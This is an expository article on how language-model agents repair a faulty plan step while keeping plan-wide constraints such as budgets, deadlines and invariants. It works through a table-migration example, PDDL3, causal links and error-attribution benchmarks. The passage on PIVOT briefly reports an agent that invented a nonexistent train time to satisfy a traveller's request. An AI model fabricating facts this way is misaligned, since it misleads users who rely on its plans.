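# Repairing one step of a plan without breaking the constraints that span the whole plan

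## What repairing one step involves

Plan repair means changing an existing plan so that it becomes valid, while keeping part of it. A plan is a set of steps, usually in order, meant to lead from a starting state to a goal. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on broken plans since the early 1970s. A plan can break because the world differs from what the planner expected, or because the goal has changed. Someone may also read a plan before it runs and find that one step is unsafe. Changing only the faulty step often works, but some requirements, such as a budget or a deadline, depend on several steps together, and fixing one step can make the plan violate one of these requirements.

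Language-model agents run into this problem whenever they revise their own plans. Such an agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. For example, the model chooses to query a database, the software runs the query and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses its next action. Many agents write out a plan before they act, and several recent designs repair that plan one part at a time. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), a planner writes the plan and an executor carries it out. After a failure, the executor marks a step or the subgoal around it, and the planner rewrites only the marked region. *SAGE* (2026) also confines each repair to the subgoal that failed. In tests with failures injected partway through a run, this approach took 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer model calls than replanning the whole task, and the agent recovered equally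 often.

Changing one step can make a plan miss its deadline even if the text of every other step stays the same, so the whole plan has to be checked after a repair. Existing tools for this are limited. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) covers systems that check an agent's actions against safety rules. When a plan breaks a rule, nearly all of them block the action, log it and continue, or abort the task. One replaces the offending action with a permitted one. None produces a new sequence of steps that satisfies every safety constraint and still works toward the goal. According to the survey, this is difficult partly because repair methods work on formal descriptions of plans, whereas agents write their plans in ordinary language.

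### A plan for moving a table

Suppose a company wants to move a table of customer records to a new server, and its agent proposes five steps:

1. Set the service to read-only (1 minute).
2. Copy the table to the new server (30 minutes).
3. Switch traffic to the copy (3 minutes).
4. Delete the old table (2 minutes).
5. Allow writes again (1 minute).

Read-only means that customers can look up records but cannot change them. If they could, a change they made to the old table during copying might never reach the new one.

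The company sets four conditions. Customers must be able to read the table at all times. The read-only period, from the end of step 1 until the service accepts writes again at the end of step 5, may last at most 45 minutes. The whole job may last at most 60 minutes. When the job ends, the old table must be gone and the service must accept writes. The plan meets all four conditions, with 36 minutes of read-only service and 37 minutes in total.

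Planning researchers describe a plan like this one by its states. A state is the collection of facts that are true at a given moment. Each step has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which it makes true or false. Switching traffic, for instance, has the precondition that a complete copy exists on the new server. Its effects are that traffic now goes to the copy and no longer goes to the old table. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, write the general rule as

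s′ = (s ∖ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺

where s is the state before the step, eff⁻ the facts that the step makes false and eff⁺ the facts that it makes true. To get the new state s′, take the old one, strike out eff⁻ and add eff⁺. A plan solves the problem if every step finds its preconditions true when its turn comes and the goal is true in the last state.

A precondition is local, so anyone who knows the state just before step 3 can tell whether step 3 can run. The 45-minute limit is a plan-wide constraint, which means that whether it is met depends on several steps or on the whole run. The rule that customers can always read the table is also a plan-wide constraint. It is an invariant as well, because it must hold at every moment and not only at the end.

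Step 4 deletes the old table before anyone has compared it with the copy, so any rows lost in copying are gone for good. This is a local hazard, a danger that a reviewer can point to at one step. In planning terms, the reviewer is adding a precondition to step 4, that a comparison has found the two tables to match, and no earlier step makes that true. The comparison takes 15 minutes and has its own precondition, that the copy has not changed since it was made. Otherwise a customer's new address would look like a copying error.

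### Three ways to fix step 4

Edit A inserts the comparison directly before step 4, as the reviewer's complaint suggests, and this removes the hazard. Every precondition holds, including the comparison's, because the service is still read-only and the copy cannot have changed. The edited plan is a solution by Saetti and Scala's definition, which does not include durations, but the service now stays read-only for 51 minutes.

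Edit B drops step 4, which deletes the old table. The plan can no longer delete the table too early, and the job takes two minutes less. But the old table is still in place at the end, which the company ruled out.

In Edit C, the agent spends 2 minutes taking a snapshot, or frozen duplicate, of the copy right after the copying finishes. It then switches traffic and allows writes. After that, it compares the snapshot with the old table and deletes the old table if they match. Customers may be changing the live copy by then, but the snapshot stays the same, and so does the old table, because it no longer receives traffic.

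| Plan | Read-only period (limit 45) | Whole job (limit 60) | Old table gone at the end | Hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 min | 37 min | yes | no |
| Edit A | 51 min | 52 min | yes | yes |
| Edit B | 34 min | 35 min | no | yes |
| Edit C | 36 min | 54 min | yes | yes |

The original plan had 23 minutes to spare in the job as a whole but only 9 in the read-only period. A fails because it puts a 15-minute comparison inside that period. C moves the comparison outside and adds a 2-minute snapshot inside, but it also moves the 2-minute deletion out, so the period stays at 36 minutes.

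An agent that noticed the overrun in A could easily leave out the snapshot and just allow writes before the comparison. This second repair would shorten the read-only period to 34 minutes, but it would introduce a fault that the first repair didn't have. Customers could change the copy while the agent is checking it, which breaks the comparison's precondition.

### Repair, replanning and the distance between plans

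The two broad responses to a broken plan are repair and replanning, which means making a new plan from the current state without trying to keep the old one. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared the two and argued that stability, meaning a new plan's closeness to the old one, is valuable in itself. People may already have checked the old plan and would have to check every change, and others may have made arrangements around it.

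How much it matters to preserve the existing plan depends on the setting. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues give the example of a planetary rover in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*. When a rock blocks the rover's path, it does best to discard the old route and compute a new one at once. It has more reason to preserve its wider schedule of activities, because human controllers on Earth have to approve each change and another rover may depend on this one to transmit its results. They also describe an early robot system, built around the planner STRIPS, that combined the two responses. A monitor detected when execution had gone wrong and sent the changed state to the planner, which returned a short sequence of actions leading back to a point from which the original plan could resume.

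Replanning the table move might lead to a quite different method, such as forwarding every write to both servers so that the service never has to be read-only. That plan could well be better, but nobody at the company would have reviewed it.

The right repair also depends on the current state. If the reviewer speaks up only after step 3, the service has already been read-only for 33 minutes. A comparison started then would exceed the limit, but a snapshot would still fit within it.

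To compare repairs by size, researchers need a measure. Saetti and Scala take theirs from Fox and colleagues:

D(π, π′) = |π ∖ π′| + |π′ ∖ π|

Here π is the old plan and π′ the new one. The first term counts the actions in the old plan that are missing from the new one, and the second counts the actions added in the new one. Repetitions count, so if copying the table appears once in the old plan and twice in an otherwise identical new plan, the distance is 1.

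Edit A removes nothing and adds the comparison, so its distance is 0 + 1 = 1. Edit B removes the deletion and adds nothing, so its distance is 1 + 0 = 1. Edit C is the only one that doesn't fail, but it has the largest distance, 0 + 2 = 2, because it removes nothing and adds both the snapshot and the comparison.

That is no objection to the measure as Saetti and Scala use it. They define the best repair as the plan at the smallest distance from the old one *among the plans that solve the problem*. Once the 45-minute limit is part of the problem, edit A is not a candidate at all, however close it is. Distance can rank valid repairs, but it cannot show that a repair is valid, and an agent that aims for a small change without checking the constraints has kept only the easy half of the definition. (Finding the closest valid plan can be very hard computationally.)

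The measure also ignores the order of steps, so moving a step adds nothing to the distance. Edit C also moves the deletion to after the step that allows writes, but its distance of 2 doesn't include that move. Talamadupula and colleagues give the example of two plans with the same two actions in opposite order. The distance between them is zero, though their results may differ. In the table move, swapping steps 3 and 4 of the original plan also gives a distance of 0, but the agent would then delete the old table while customers are still reading from it, and the service would be down until the switch is done. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest comparing causal links too, which record which step supplies a condition that a later step needs.

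### HACKER and the Sussman anomaly

The trouble with local patches entered artificial intelligence through HACKER, a program that Gerald Sussman built at MIT for his doctorate. *Teaching of Procedures* (Sussman, 1972) observes that programmers are given a problem to solve, not an exact algorithm, and that they nearly always have an existing program that almost fits, which they patch. HACKER worked the same way. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) describes how it kept a library of procedures, tried one that seemed to suit the problem, and wrote a new one if none did. Much later, Sussman named the strategy "Problem Solving By Debugging Almost-Right Plans" in his lecture slides *An Educational Vision*.

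HACKER's world consisted of blocks on a table and a hand that could lift one block at a time. When HACKER was asked to put block A on block B while a third block sat on A, its procedure failed with an error message that identified the unmet precondition. HACKER then wrote code to clear A and inserted it before the move. Edit A in the table move follows the same pattern of finding the missing precondition and adding a step to satisfy it.

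Patches of this kind could do damage. *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, the MIT laboratory's funding request to the US Defense Department's research agency, gives a small example. The program has to put a blue block on a green one, but a pyramid is on top of the green block. It moves the pyramid onto the blue block. This clears the green block, as the subgoal required, but now the hand can't move the blue one. Sussman's remedy was "protection", a marker on a condition that has to stay true for a while. If a later action would make a protected condition false, the program stops and looks for another way.

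Sometimes reordering the steps was enough to fix the plan. To build a tower with A on B and B on C from three blocks on the table, a naive program puts A on B first. It then has to take A off to lift B, which violates the protection on the finished subgoal. The patch puts B on C first, then A on B. Sussman worked this through by hand at first, and he noted in the progress report that the debugging knowledge was not yet coded.

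The order of the subgoals does not always offer a way out. Tate (1975), in a doctoral thesis on planning, analysed a case that Sussman had called an anomalous situation, now known to planning researchers as the Sussman anomaly. The goal is the same tower, but at the start block C sits on top of A. If the planner begins with A on B, it clears A and makes the move, and then has to undo it to get at B. If it begins with B on C, it buries A under two blocks and has to take that apart instead. HACKER noticed the violation, reversed the two subgoals and met a second violation. It then let the protection lapse and arrived at the same five-step plan as STRIPS:

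clear A; put A on B; clear B; put B on C; put A on B.

Three steps are enough: clear A, put B on C, put A on B. Tate pointed out that a planner can't produce this sequence by finishing one subgoal before starting the other, whichever comes first. It has to start one subgoal, complete the other, and then return to the first. Edit C interleaves the steps of the table move in the same way. The agent starts the check by taking the snapshot, then switches traffic and allows writes, and finishes the check afterwards.

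Protection would not have caught edit A, though, because it catches actions that make a protected fact false, and the comparison makes nothing false. The read-only period gets too long because the durations of several harmless steps add up. A program can detect that only if it has the limit and a way to add the durations.

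## Stating the plan-wide constraints so that they can be checked

An agent repairing a plan can protect only the requirements that someone has stated. If an engineer had known about the 45-minute limit but not written it down, edit A would have passed every check.

Constraints differ in what a checker has to track as it goes through a plan. The table move has examples of six common forms. The last example is new because edit C puts a snapshot next to the copy on the new server, and the disk has to hold both.

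| Form | Example | What the checker keeps | When a violation is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Old table gone, writes allowed | The last state | At the end |
| Invariant | Customers can read the table | The current state | In the first state where it is false |
| Ordering | Compare before deleting | Whether the comparison has succeeded | On deletion without a successful comparison |
| Running total | At most 45 read-only minutes | Minutes used so far | When the total passes 45 |
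| Deadline | Job over by minute 60 | A clock | At minute 60, if work remains |
| Shared resource | Disk space on the new server | Everything on the disk, and its capacity | When the contents exceed the capacity |

Showing that an invariant holds requires checking every state, though one state is enough to show that it is broken. An ordering rule always involves two steps. A single step can show that a running total breaks its limit only if that step exceeds the limit by itself, as a 50-minute comparison on a read-only service would.

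The step at which a total crosses its limit depends on the order of the steps, so it may not be the step that caused the overrun. In edit A, the read-only minutes total 30 after the copying, 33 after the switch and 48 after the comparison, so the comparison appears to be the cause. If the agent moves the comparison to straight after the copying, the total is exactly 45 when the comparison ends, which is still within the limit. The total then crosses the limit during the switch, which nobody has changed.

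Later steps can make up for some failures but not others. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that declares a problem unsolvable if the starting state already breaks an invariant or an ordering rule, because no later step can undo the violation. A requirement that something happen at least once can still be met until the plan ends, so an agent can satisfy it by adding a step at the end. To fix a broken invariant, the agent has to change the plan at or before the point where the invariant breaks.

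### PDDL3 and temporal logic

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for describing planning problems to a planner. A domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file gives the starting state and the goal. In earlier versions a goal concerned only the last state. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added constraints on the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. Four of them matter most here:

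- `(always φ)`: φ is true in every state.
- `(sometime φ)`: φ is true in at least one state.
- `(sometime-before φ ψ)`: if φ is true in some state, ψ was true in an earlier one.
- `(at-most-once φ)`: φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch of states.

The symbols φ and ψ stand for conditions, which may compare numbers. The company's four conditions and the reviewer's demand then look like this:

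```
(always (customers-can-read))
(always (<= (read-only-minutes) 45))
(always (<= (minutes-elapsed) 60))
(at end (and (old-table-deleted) (writes-allowed)))
(sometime-before (old-table-deleted) (tables-match))
```

The number in the second line starts at 0, and each step that runs while the service is read-only adds its duration:

read-only-minutes = Σ dᵢ, over all steps i that run while the service is read-only

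For the original plan this gives 30 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 36. Edit B satisfies the last line and violates only the condition on the final state. PDDL3 also has a deadline operator, `(within 60 φ)`, but it only requires φ to be true at some point up to minute 60. The agent could meet that requirement and then keep working past minute 60, so a limit on elapsed time fits the company's wording better.

All these constraints describe states. Gerevini and Long saw that rules about steps would be useful too, but left them out, so the ordering rule above has to refer to the facts that result from the comparison and the deletion. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* later introduced constraints on the actions themselves. A checker can also test only the changes in the plan's model. If the switch cut customers off for a minute and the model described only its result, the first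 line would pass the check even though customers got error messages.

The operators are close relatives of linear temporal logic, which computer scientists first used to specify concurrent programs. Its standard form treats runs as endless. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine the version for runs that end, as plans do. In it, □φ means that φ holds from now until the last state, and ◇φ that φ holds now or later. The formula φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every moment before that. The ordering rule becomes

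¬deleted U match

where ¬ means "not". This differs slightly from the PDDL3 line. It requires a successful comparison even if the agent never deletes anything, and it lets both facts become true in the same state.

A formula's meaning can also change when a run is finite. On an endless run, □◇φ means that φ is true infinitely often, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite run it means only that φ is true in the last state. A rule copied from the specification of a permanent service could therefore constrain only the last state of the plan. The logic also has no numbers, only facts that are true or false, so PDDL3 suits the read-only limit better.

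### From a plan-wide rule to a check at each step

A checker can enforce a plan-wide rule one step at a time if the state contains the right records. *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2024) converts PDDL3 constraints into ordinary preconditions and effects. Their program adds a flag for each ordering rule, a clock, and a number that stores when a pending deadline began. For each action, it then works out what must be true beforehand so that the constraint still holds afterwards. If x has to stay above 10 and an action lowers x by 2, the action gets the precondition x > 12.

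In the table move, a 15-minute comparison on a read-only service gets the precondition that `read-only-minutes` is at most 30. In Edit A, the value is 33 before the comparison, so the comparison can't run. If the comparison comes straight after the copying, the value is 30 and the comparison can run, but it raises the value to 45, and the 3-minute switch that follows requires at most 42. Passing the check at one step therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish the plan. The checks are reliable over a whole plan. Bonassi and colleagues proved that the converted problem has a valid plan exactly when the original has one.

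### How well language models handle a stated constraint

Agents usually receive their constraints as sentences. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025; published at the ACL conference in July 2026) introduces CoPE, a benchmark for measuring how one such sentence affects planning. CoPE has four categories of constraint. Initial constraints change the starting state, and goal constraints change the goal. Action constraints restrict the steps, for instance by requiring the agent to move the yellow block right after the red one. State constraints restrict the situations along the way, for instance by banning stacks higher than one block.

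The researchers wrote 100 constraints for BlocksWorld, in which an arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and 100 for CoinCollector, in which a player looks for a coin in a house. One more dataset uses 50 blocks per problem, and another replaces all names with meaningless ones. Gemini-3-Flash, three DeepSeek models and two Qwen models either wrote the plan directly or described the problem in a formal language for a solver. A validator then ran each plan through a model of the world and reported what failed.

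| Model and task | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash writes the plan, BlocksWorld | 98% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 writes the plan, BlocksWorld | 91% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning writes the plan, BlocksWorld | 47% | 8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash writes PDDL, BlocksWorld | 97% | 60% |
| Gemini-3-Flash writes the plan, 50 blocks | 97% | 42% |
| Gemini-3-Flash writes the plan, meaningless names | 88% | 25% |

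Huang and colleagues say that performance halved, which is roughly right, although the strongest model lost less than half on ordinary BlocksWorld. The figures combine all four categories, including changes to the start and the goal, so they don't isolate the effect of plan-wide constraints. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

Writing constraints in PDDL3, a notation designed for them, did not help. Gemini-3-Flash scored 58% with PDDL3 and 60% with plain PDDL. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, PDDL3 did worst on state constraints. They suspect that the models' training data included too little PDDL3, since it led to more syntax errors. Plain PDDL is difficult because the model has to invent the facts that a checker needs. For a rule that the player must visit the corridor before the pantry, the reference solution adds a fact recording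 the visit and makes it a precondition for entering the pantry. Gemini-3-Flash improved from 60% to 74% when it first described the problem without the constraint and then edited the constraint in. The other models had mixed results with this method.

### Formal problems that misstate the task

A formal problem can be free of syntax errors, and a planner can solve it, while it describes something other than what the user asked for. The read-only limit shows how easily this happens. An agent could also write it as

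```
(always-within 45 (read-only) (writes-allowed))
```

meaning that whenever the service is read-only, writes must be possible again within 45 minutes. This version and the sum agree on every plan so far: they accept the original and edit C, and reject edit A. But suppose a new plan makes the service read-only twice, for 30 minutes each time. The sum is 60 and rejects the plan, whereas the other formula accepts it. No planner can tell the company which one it meant. Adding `(at-most-once (read-only))` would rule out the second period and remove the disagreement.

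*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, in a workshop at the planning conference ICAPS, 2026) measured the gap between acceptable and faithful translations. A language model wrote a problem file from a task in ordinary English and a correct domain file. The researchers' program accepted the file if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that a validator approved, and was judged faithful to the text by a critic, which was a second call to a language model. Otherwise the model got feedback and could revise the file, with three attempts in all. The researchers then compared each result with a reference file, ignoring differences in object names.

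The gap between files the program accepted and files that matched the reference was widest on 60 problems involving numbers or durations. With one worked example in the prompt, the program accepted 73% of gpt-4.1-mini's files, 97% of gpt-5.5's and all of opus-4.7's. Only 7%, 13% and 22%, respectively, matched the reference.

These figures overstate the number of errors, because a task can have several correct descriptions. For some simpler problems, the researchers could test whether two files meant the same thing. In one such set, all of opus-4.7's final files were equivalent to the reference, but only 77% matched its structure. The researchers had no such test for the problems with numbers and durations, so the true error rate there is unknown.

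In one error found by hand, the text asked for a rover to collect a soil sample with as few recharges as possible. The generated file had the right sampling goal but no instruction to minimise recharges, and the critic accepted it. An agent repairing the rover's plan from that file could add recharges freely. The researchers inspected 24 of the critic's verdicts on gpt-4.1-mini's files and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files it had accepted were unfaithful, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to rely on such a critic alone to check that a constraint has been translated correctly.

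### Constraints that nobody stated

Edit C satisfies everything on the company's list, yet it has a weakness that edit A lacks. Suppose the comparison finds missing rows. Under edit A the service is still read-only, so the agent can simply go back to the old table and copy it again. Under edit C customers have already been changing the new copy, and going back would lose their changes. The company may well care about this, but it never said that the old table must remain a usable fallback until the comparison has succeeded. In PDDL3 it could write

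```
(always (or (tables-match) (old-table-up-to-date)))
```

Writing standing rules down once is part of the remedy. Gerevini and Long allow constraints in the domain file, so every problem in the domain inherits them. Their examples are safety conditions, legal requirements and operating procedures. A written list also helps when an agent loses track of a requirement over a long conversation.

Someone has to ask about the rest. The six forms in the table above can prompt questions such as what must never stop working, what has to come first, what could run out, and who else is using it. It also helps to show people a concrete plan that satisfies one reading of a constraint but violates another. Most people will find it easier to say whether two read-only periods of 30 minutes are acceptable than to choose between two formulas. Rosa and colleagues propose explaining the formal problem back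 to the user and correcting it in dialogue, but their experiments gave the model the whole description at once and did not test this.

### Hard constraints and preferences

If the company makes the fallback rule binding, edit C fails along with edit A, but the company may prefer to keep edit C and accept the risk. PDDL3 separates hard constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy, from preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty. The user gives each preference a weight, and the planner looks for the valid plan whose violated preferences have the lowest total weight. Gerevini and Long's *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* gives an example with three preferences weighted 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the second and third has a penalty of 6, so it is better than one that violates the first and third, which has a penalty of 11.

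The penalty for violating a preference is the same however large the violation is. If the 45-minute limit were a preference, 46 minutes of read-only service would incur the same penalty as 400. A company that cares about the size of the overrun has to include the number of minutes in the objective that the planner minimizes.

Turning a hard limit into a preference can also bring back a repair that the limit had ruled out. Suppose an agent minimises plan distance plus a penalty w for exceeding 45 minutes. The total is 1 + w for edit A and 2 for edit C, so the agent chooses edit A whenever w is below 1.

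## Finding the step to change and everything that depends on it

The reviewer pointed to step 4, but repairing it can affect other steps. Before editing, the agent has to know which steps depend on the one it will change, and which existing steps a new one could interfere with. Planning programs have kept records for this purpose since the 1970s.

### Causal links and threats

Tate's planner NONLIN, which followed his work on the Sussman anomaly, stored the reasons for a plan's steps along with the plan, as causal links from the step that supplies a condition to the later step that needs it. The original table move has four:

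| Supplied by | Condition | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set to read-only | Customers can't change the table | 2. Copy |
| 2. Copy | A complete copy exists | 3. Switch traffic |
| 3. Switch traffic | The old table gets no traffic | 4. Delete the old table |
| 3. Switch traffic | Traffic goes to the copy | 5. Allow writes |

No link joins steps 4 and 5, so the agent could run them in either order. A partial-order planner leaves such choices open as long as it can and records only the orderings the plan requires. *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (McAllester and Rosenblatt, 1991) gives a short algorithm of this kind, based on NONLIN. It is sound (every plan it returns works) and complete (it finds a plan whenever one exists), and it never examines the same partial plan twice. Because of the links, the planner doesn't have to test every possible ordering of an unfinished plan. The plan is finished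 once every precondition has a link and no other step can break a link.

A step threatens a link if it could run between the link's two steps and make the condition false. The planner can order the threatening step before the step that supplies the condition or after the step that needs it. If neither order is possible, the planner has to go back and choose a different step somewhere in the plan.

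Adding the reviewer's comparison to the table move creates a new link from copying to comparing, because the comparison needs a copy that has not changed since it was made. Allowing writes threatens this link, because customers could then change the copy. (Simple planning models assume that only the agent's own steps change the world, so they have to treat the customers' changes as an effect of allowing writes.) The agent can't allow writes before copying, because allowing writes requires the switch, and the switch requires the copy. It can either allow writes after the comparison, as in edit A, or give the comparison a different supplier, which in edit C is the snapshot.

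Planners usually treat the goal as a dummy last step whose preconditions are the goal conditions. Step 4 therefore links to the end of the plan, because it supplies the condition that the old table is gone. Edit B removes step 4 and leaves that condition without a supplier, so an agent can reject the edit from the links alone. It can also reject swapping steps 3 and 4, even though the swap has a plan distance of zero, because step 4 would then delete the table before step 3 had made that safe.

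### The footprint of a change

The footprint of a change is the changed step together with all steps that depend on it, directly or through others. An agent finds it by following the links forward. If step 1 of the table move fails, the footprint is the whole plan, because everything else rests on it. The footprint of step 2 has four steps and that of step 3 has three. Steps 4 and 5 support no other step, so each has a footprint of one. If all five steps are equally likely to break, the expected size is

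(5 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 2.8

The same calculation works for any plan. Let n be the number of steps and r(a) the number of other steps that depend on step a. The footprint of a then has 1 + r(a) steps, and the average over all steps is

(1/n) · Σ (1 + r(a)) = 1 + R/n

where R is the sum of all the r(a). In other words, R counts the ordered pairs of steps joined by a path of links. In the table move, four steps depend on step 1, three on step 2 and two on step 3, so R is 9, and 1 + 9/5 is again 2.8.

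R can't exceed the number of pairs of steps, n(n − 1)/2, because two steps can't each depend on the other. A fully serial plan, in which every step depends on all the earlier ones, reaches this maximum and has an expected footprint of (n + 1)/2. For five steps that is 3, so the table move is almost as fragile as a five-step plan can be. How the steps depend on each other matters more in longer plans. A single chain of 20 steps has an expected footprint of 10.5, and splitting it into four independent chains of five reduces that to 3.

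The formula comes from *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), an investment firm's working paper that uses the footprint to work out when repair stops being worthwhile. Software engineers have a similar measure, the "propagation cost" of a system, and they also follow dependencies to choose which tests to rerun after a change.

The average can mislead for a real plan because some steps are more likely to fail than others. In the table move, copying takes 30 of the 37 minutes, and if it is also the step most likely to fail, the typical footprint is closer to 4. The formula also covers only one broken step at a time. When several steps break, their footprints may overlap, so the sum of their sizes is only an upper limit on the combined footprint.

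Tewari points out that the footprint is also a worst-case estimate of the damage. If the copying tool fails and the agent uses another tool that leaves the same complete copy, steps 3, 4 and 5 can stay as they were. The agent should recheck every step in the footprint, but it may have to change only the one that failed.

### Why the links are not enough

Causal links miss the overrun in edit A, as HACKER's protection would, because the comparison makes nothing false and so threatens no link. The footprint of the comparison doesn't reveal the overrun either, because it contains only the comparison and the deletion.

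Step 5, which ends the read-only period, now runs 15 minutes late, but it isn't in that footprint because it needs nothing from the comparison. It has to wait for the comparison only because allowing writes earlier would threaten the comparison's link to the copying. An agent that followed such orderings as well as the links would notice that step 5 had moved, but it couldn't tell whether the delay was acceptable, because neither the links nor the orderings contain durations or limits.

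The agent therefore needs a list, kept beside the graph of links, of which steps count towards which constraint. For the original table move it could look like this:

| Constraint | Steps that count | Used | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only for at most 45 minutes | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 36 min | 9 min |
| Whole job in at most 60 minutes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 37 min | 23 min |
| Customers can always read the table | 3, 4 | | |
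| Old table gone at the end | 4 | | |
| Writes allowed at the end | 1, 5 | | |

Before inserting the comparison, the agent can see from the first two rows that the whole job has enough time for it but the read-only period doesn't. So the agent has to run the comparison outside that period or shorten something else in it.

The entries depend on the order of the steps, because a step counts towards the read-only limit only if it runs during the read-only period. In edit C, for example, the snapshot replaces the deletion in the first row. An agent that moves a step has to update the rows as well as the links.

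The list also shows that the best step to change may be one that nobody complained about. Edit A exceeds the 45-minute limit on the read-only period by 6 minutes, and moving the deletion to after step 5 saves only 2 minutes. If the agent could copy the table in 24 minutes instead of 30, edit A would meet the limit exactly. Copying isn't in the comparison's footprint, and the reviewer didn't object to it. It is on the list only because copying and the comparison both count toward the same 45 minutes.

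A deadline on the whole job connects every step to every other, because its row contains them all. The agent can still check the deadline after each edit without re-examining the whole plan. It subtracts the changed step's old duration from the total, adds the new one and compares the result with the limit.

### Tracing a failure back to a step

The reviewer told the agent which step was unsafe, but often an agent learns only that the result is wrong and has to work out where the trouble began. Suppose the copying in step 2 silently loses some rows. Deleting the old table in step 4 makes the loss permanent, and a customer discovers it a week later. The error began at step 2, but comparing the two tables before step 4 would have prevented the permanent loss.

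*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the step where an error originates from later steps that pass it on or expose it. In the paper's example, an agent assumes a parameter is 40 without checking the configuration. Several steps later it uses that value in a calculation, and later still it gives the user a wrong result. The user replies that the value in the configuration is 42. If the agent corrects only the result, it still has the wrong value for the next calculation.

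Current models find the origin of an error less than half the time, with few exceptions. Researchers usually measure this on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the decisive wrong step. Jiang and colleagues tested their method with five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi-K3. Depending on the model, the method identified the exact step in 40% to 52% of the 126 shorter runs and 22% to 31% of the 58 longer ones. More capable models were not clearly more accurate.

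Recording how steps depend on each other helps somewhat. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a model label how pairs of suspicious steps are related, such as whether the later step builds on the earlier one, corrects it, or introduces a new error. If a step merely builds on a faulty one, the search moves back to the faulty one. The method then checks whether correcting a candidate step would have led to the right answer. Its best results were 46.0% on the shorter runs and 29.1% on the longer ones. With GPT-5.4-Mini, removing the labels lowered the score from 42.0% to 37.3% on the shorter runs and from 22.2% to 18.8% on the longer ones.

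When a diagnostic tool picks the wrong step as the source of a failure, it tends to pick one that is too late. *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses failed runs of coding agents, reports that 81% of its wrong picks came after the true step, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. The tool found 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54% to 57% of those in the middle. A mistake in an early plan may not show until code written much later depends on it. An agent that repairs the step such a tool identifies will often fix a symptom and leave the cause in place.

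An agent can also find the step to change by experiment. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces one step of a failed run, redoes all the later steps and checks whether the run now succeeds. It tries three replacements for each step and counts the step as a cause of the failure if any of them works. Among the replacements that work, it chooses the one that changes the least text. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but the researchers executed the altered runs only on the programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, on mathematics, web search and medical browsing, a language model predicted the outcome.

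This kind of test finds steps where a repair is possible, and for a shared limit there may be several. In edit A, either a faster copy or a comparison outside the read-only period would turn failure into success, so the test would identify both steps as causes. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their method, which assumes that a failure has a small set of decisive steps and may be imprecise when errors in several steps interact. For an overrun, it matters less which step caused it than which step can most easily be changed to use less of the limit.

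### PIVOT

Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, built an agent that looks for the earliest faulty step and rewrites the plan only from there. The work, done at Amazon, combines four stages:

- **Plan:** Before using any tool, the model writes out the goal, the information it needs, the tool for each step, the dependencies between steps and what might go wrong.
- **Inspect:** The model compares the results of its actions with the plan, and traces any unmet requirement back to the earliest step that the evidence contradicts.
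- **Evolve:** The model keeps the steps before that point and rewrites the rest. It accepts the new version only if it judges it to be better.
- **Verify:** Before answering, the model rereads the task, lists every requirement, marks each as met or unmet, and corrects what it can without discarding the rest of its work.

"Better" here means a lower value of

L = ℓ + D + C

where ℓ measures how far the result falls short of the goal, D how far the run departed from the plan, and C the number of tool calls. The faulty step is the first one at which the departure D reaches a set threshold. A program can count tool calls, but the model has to judge much of the rest in words.

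One sample run shows how far an early error can spread. A traveller wanted a train between 6 and 7 in the morning. The agent found only a train at 16:30 and invented one at 06:40. The late arrival shortened the first day, and the itinerary had the traveller reach a scenic area at 17:35, after it had closed at 17:00. Changing the time of that visit would not have helped much. The repair was to search for trains again and rebuild both days.

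The researchers tested PIVOT on DeepPlanning, which has 120 travel-planning and 120 shopping tasks with many constraints, and on GAIA, a set of 466 questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. They used Qwen3-235B and four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They ran two versions of PIVOT. In the self-judged version, the model had to identify the unmet requirements itself. In the oracle version, the benchmark's scoring program listed them (for example, that the hotel price was outside the requested range) but did not suggest fixes.

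The comparison included four other methods. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting in a single pass, with no repair. SE-Agent generates whole runs, criticises them and recombines them. AgentDebug assigns each failure to a category and writes feedback for another attempt, and Self-Critique revises a finished plan. With Claude Opus 4.6 the scores were as follows:

| Method | Travel | Shopping | GAIA |
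|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 86.0 | 50.8 | 57.0 |
| SE-Agent | 82.8 | 53.7 | 56.4 |
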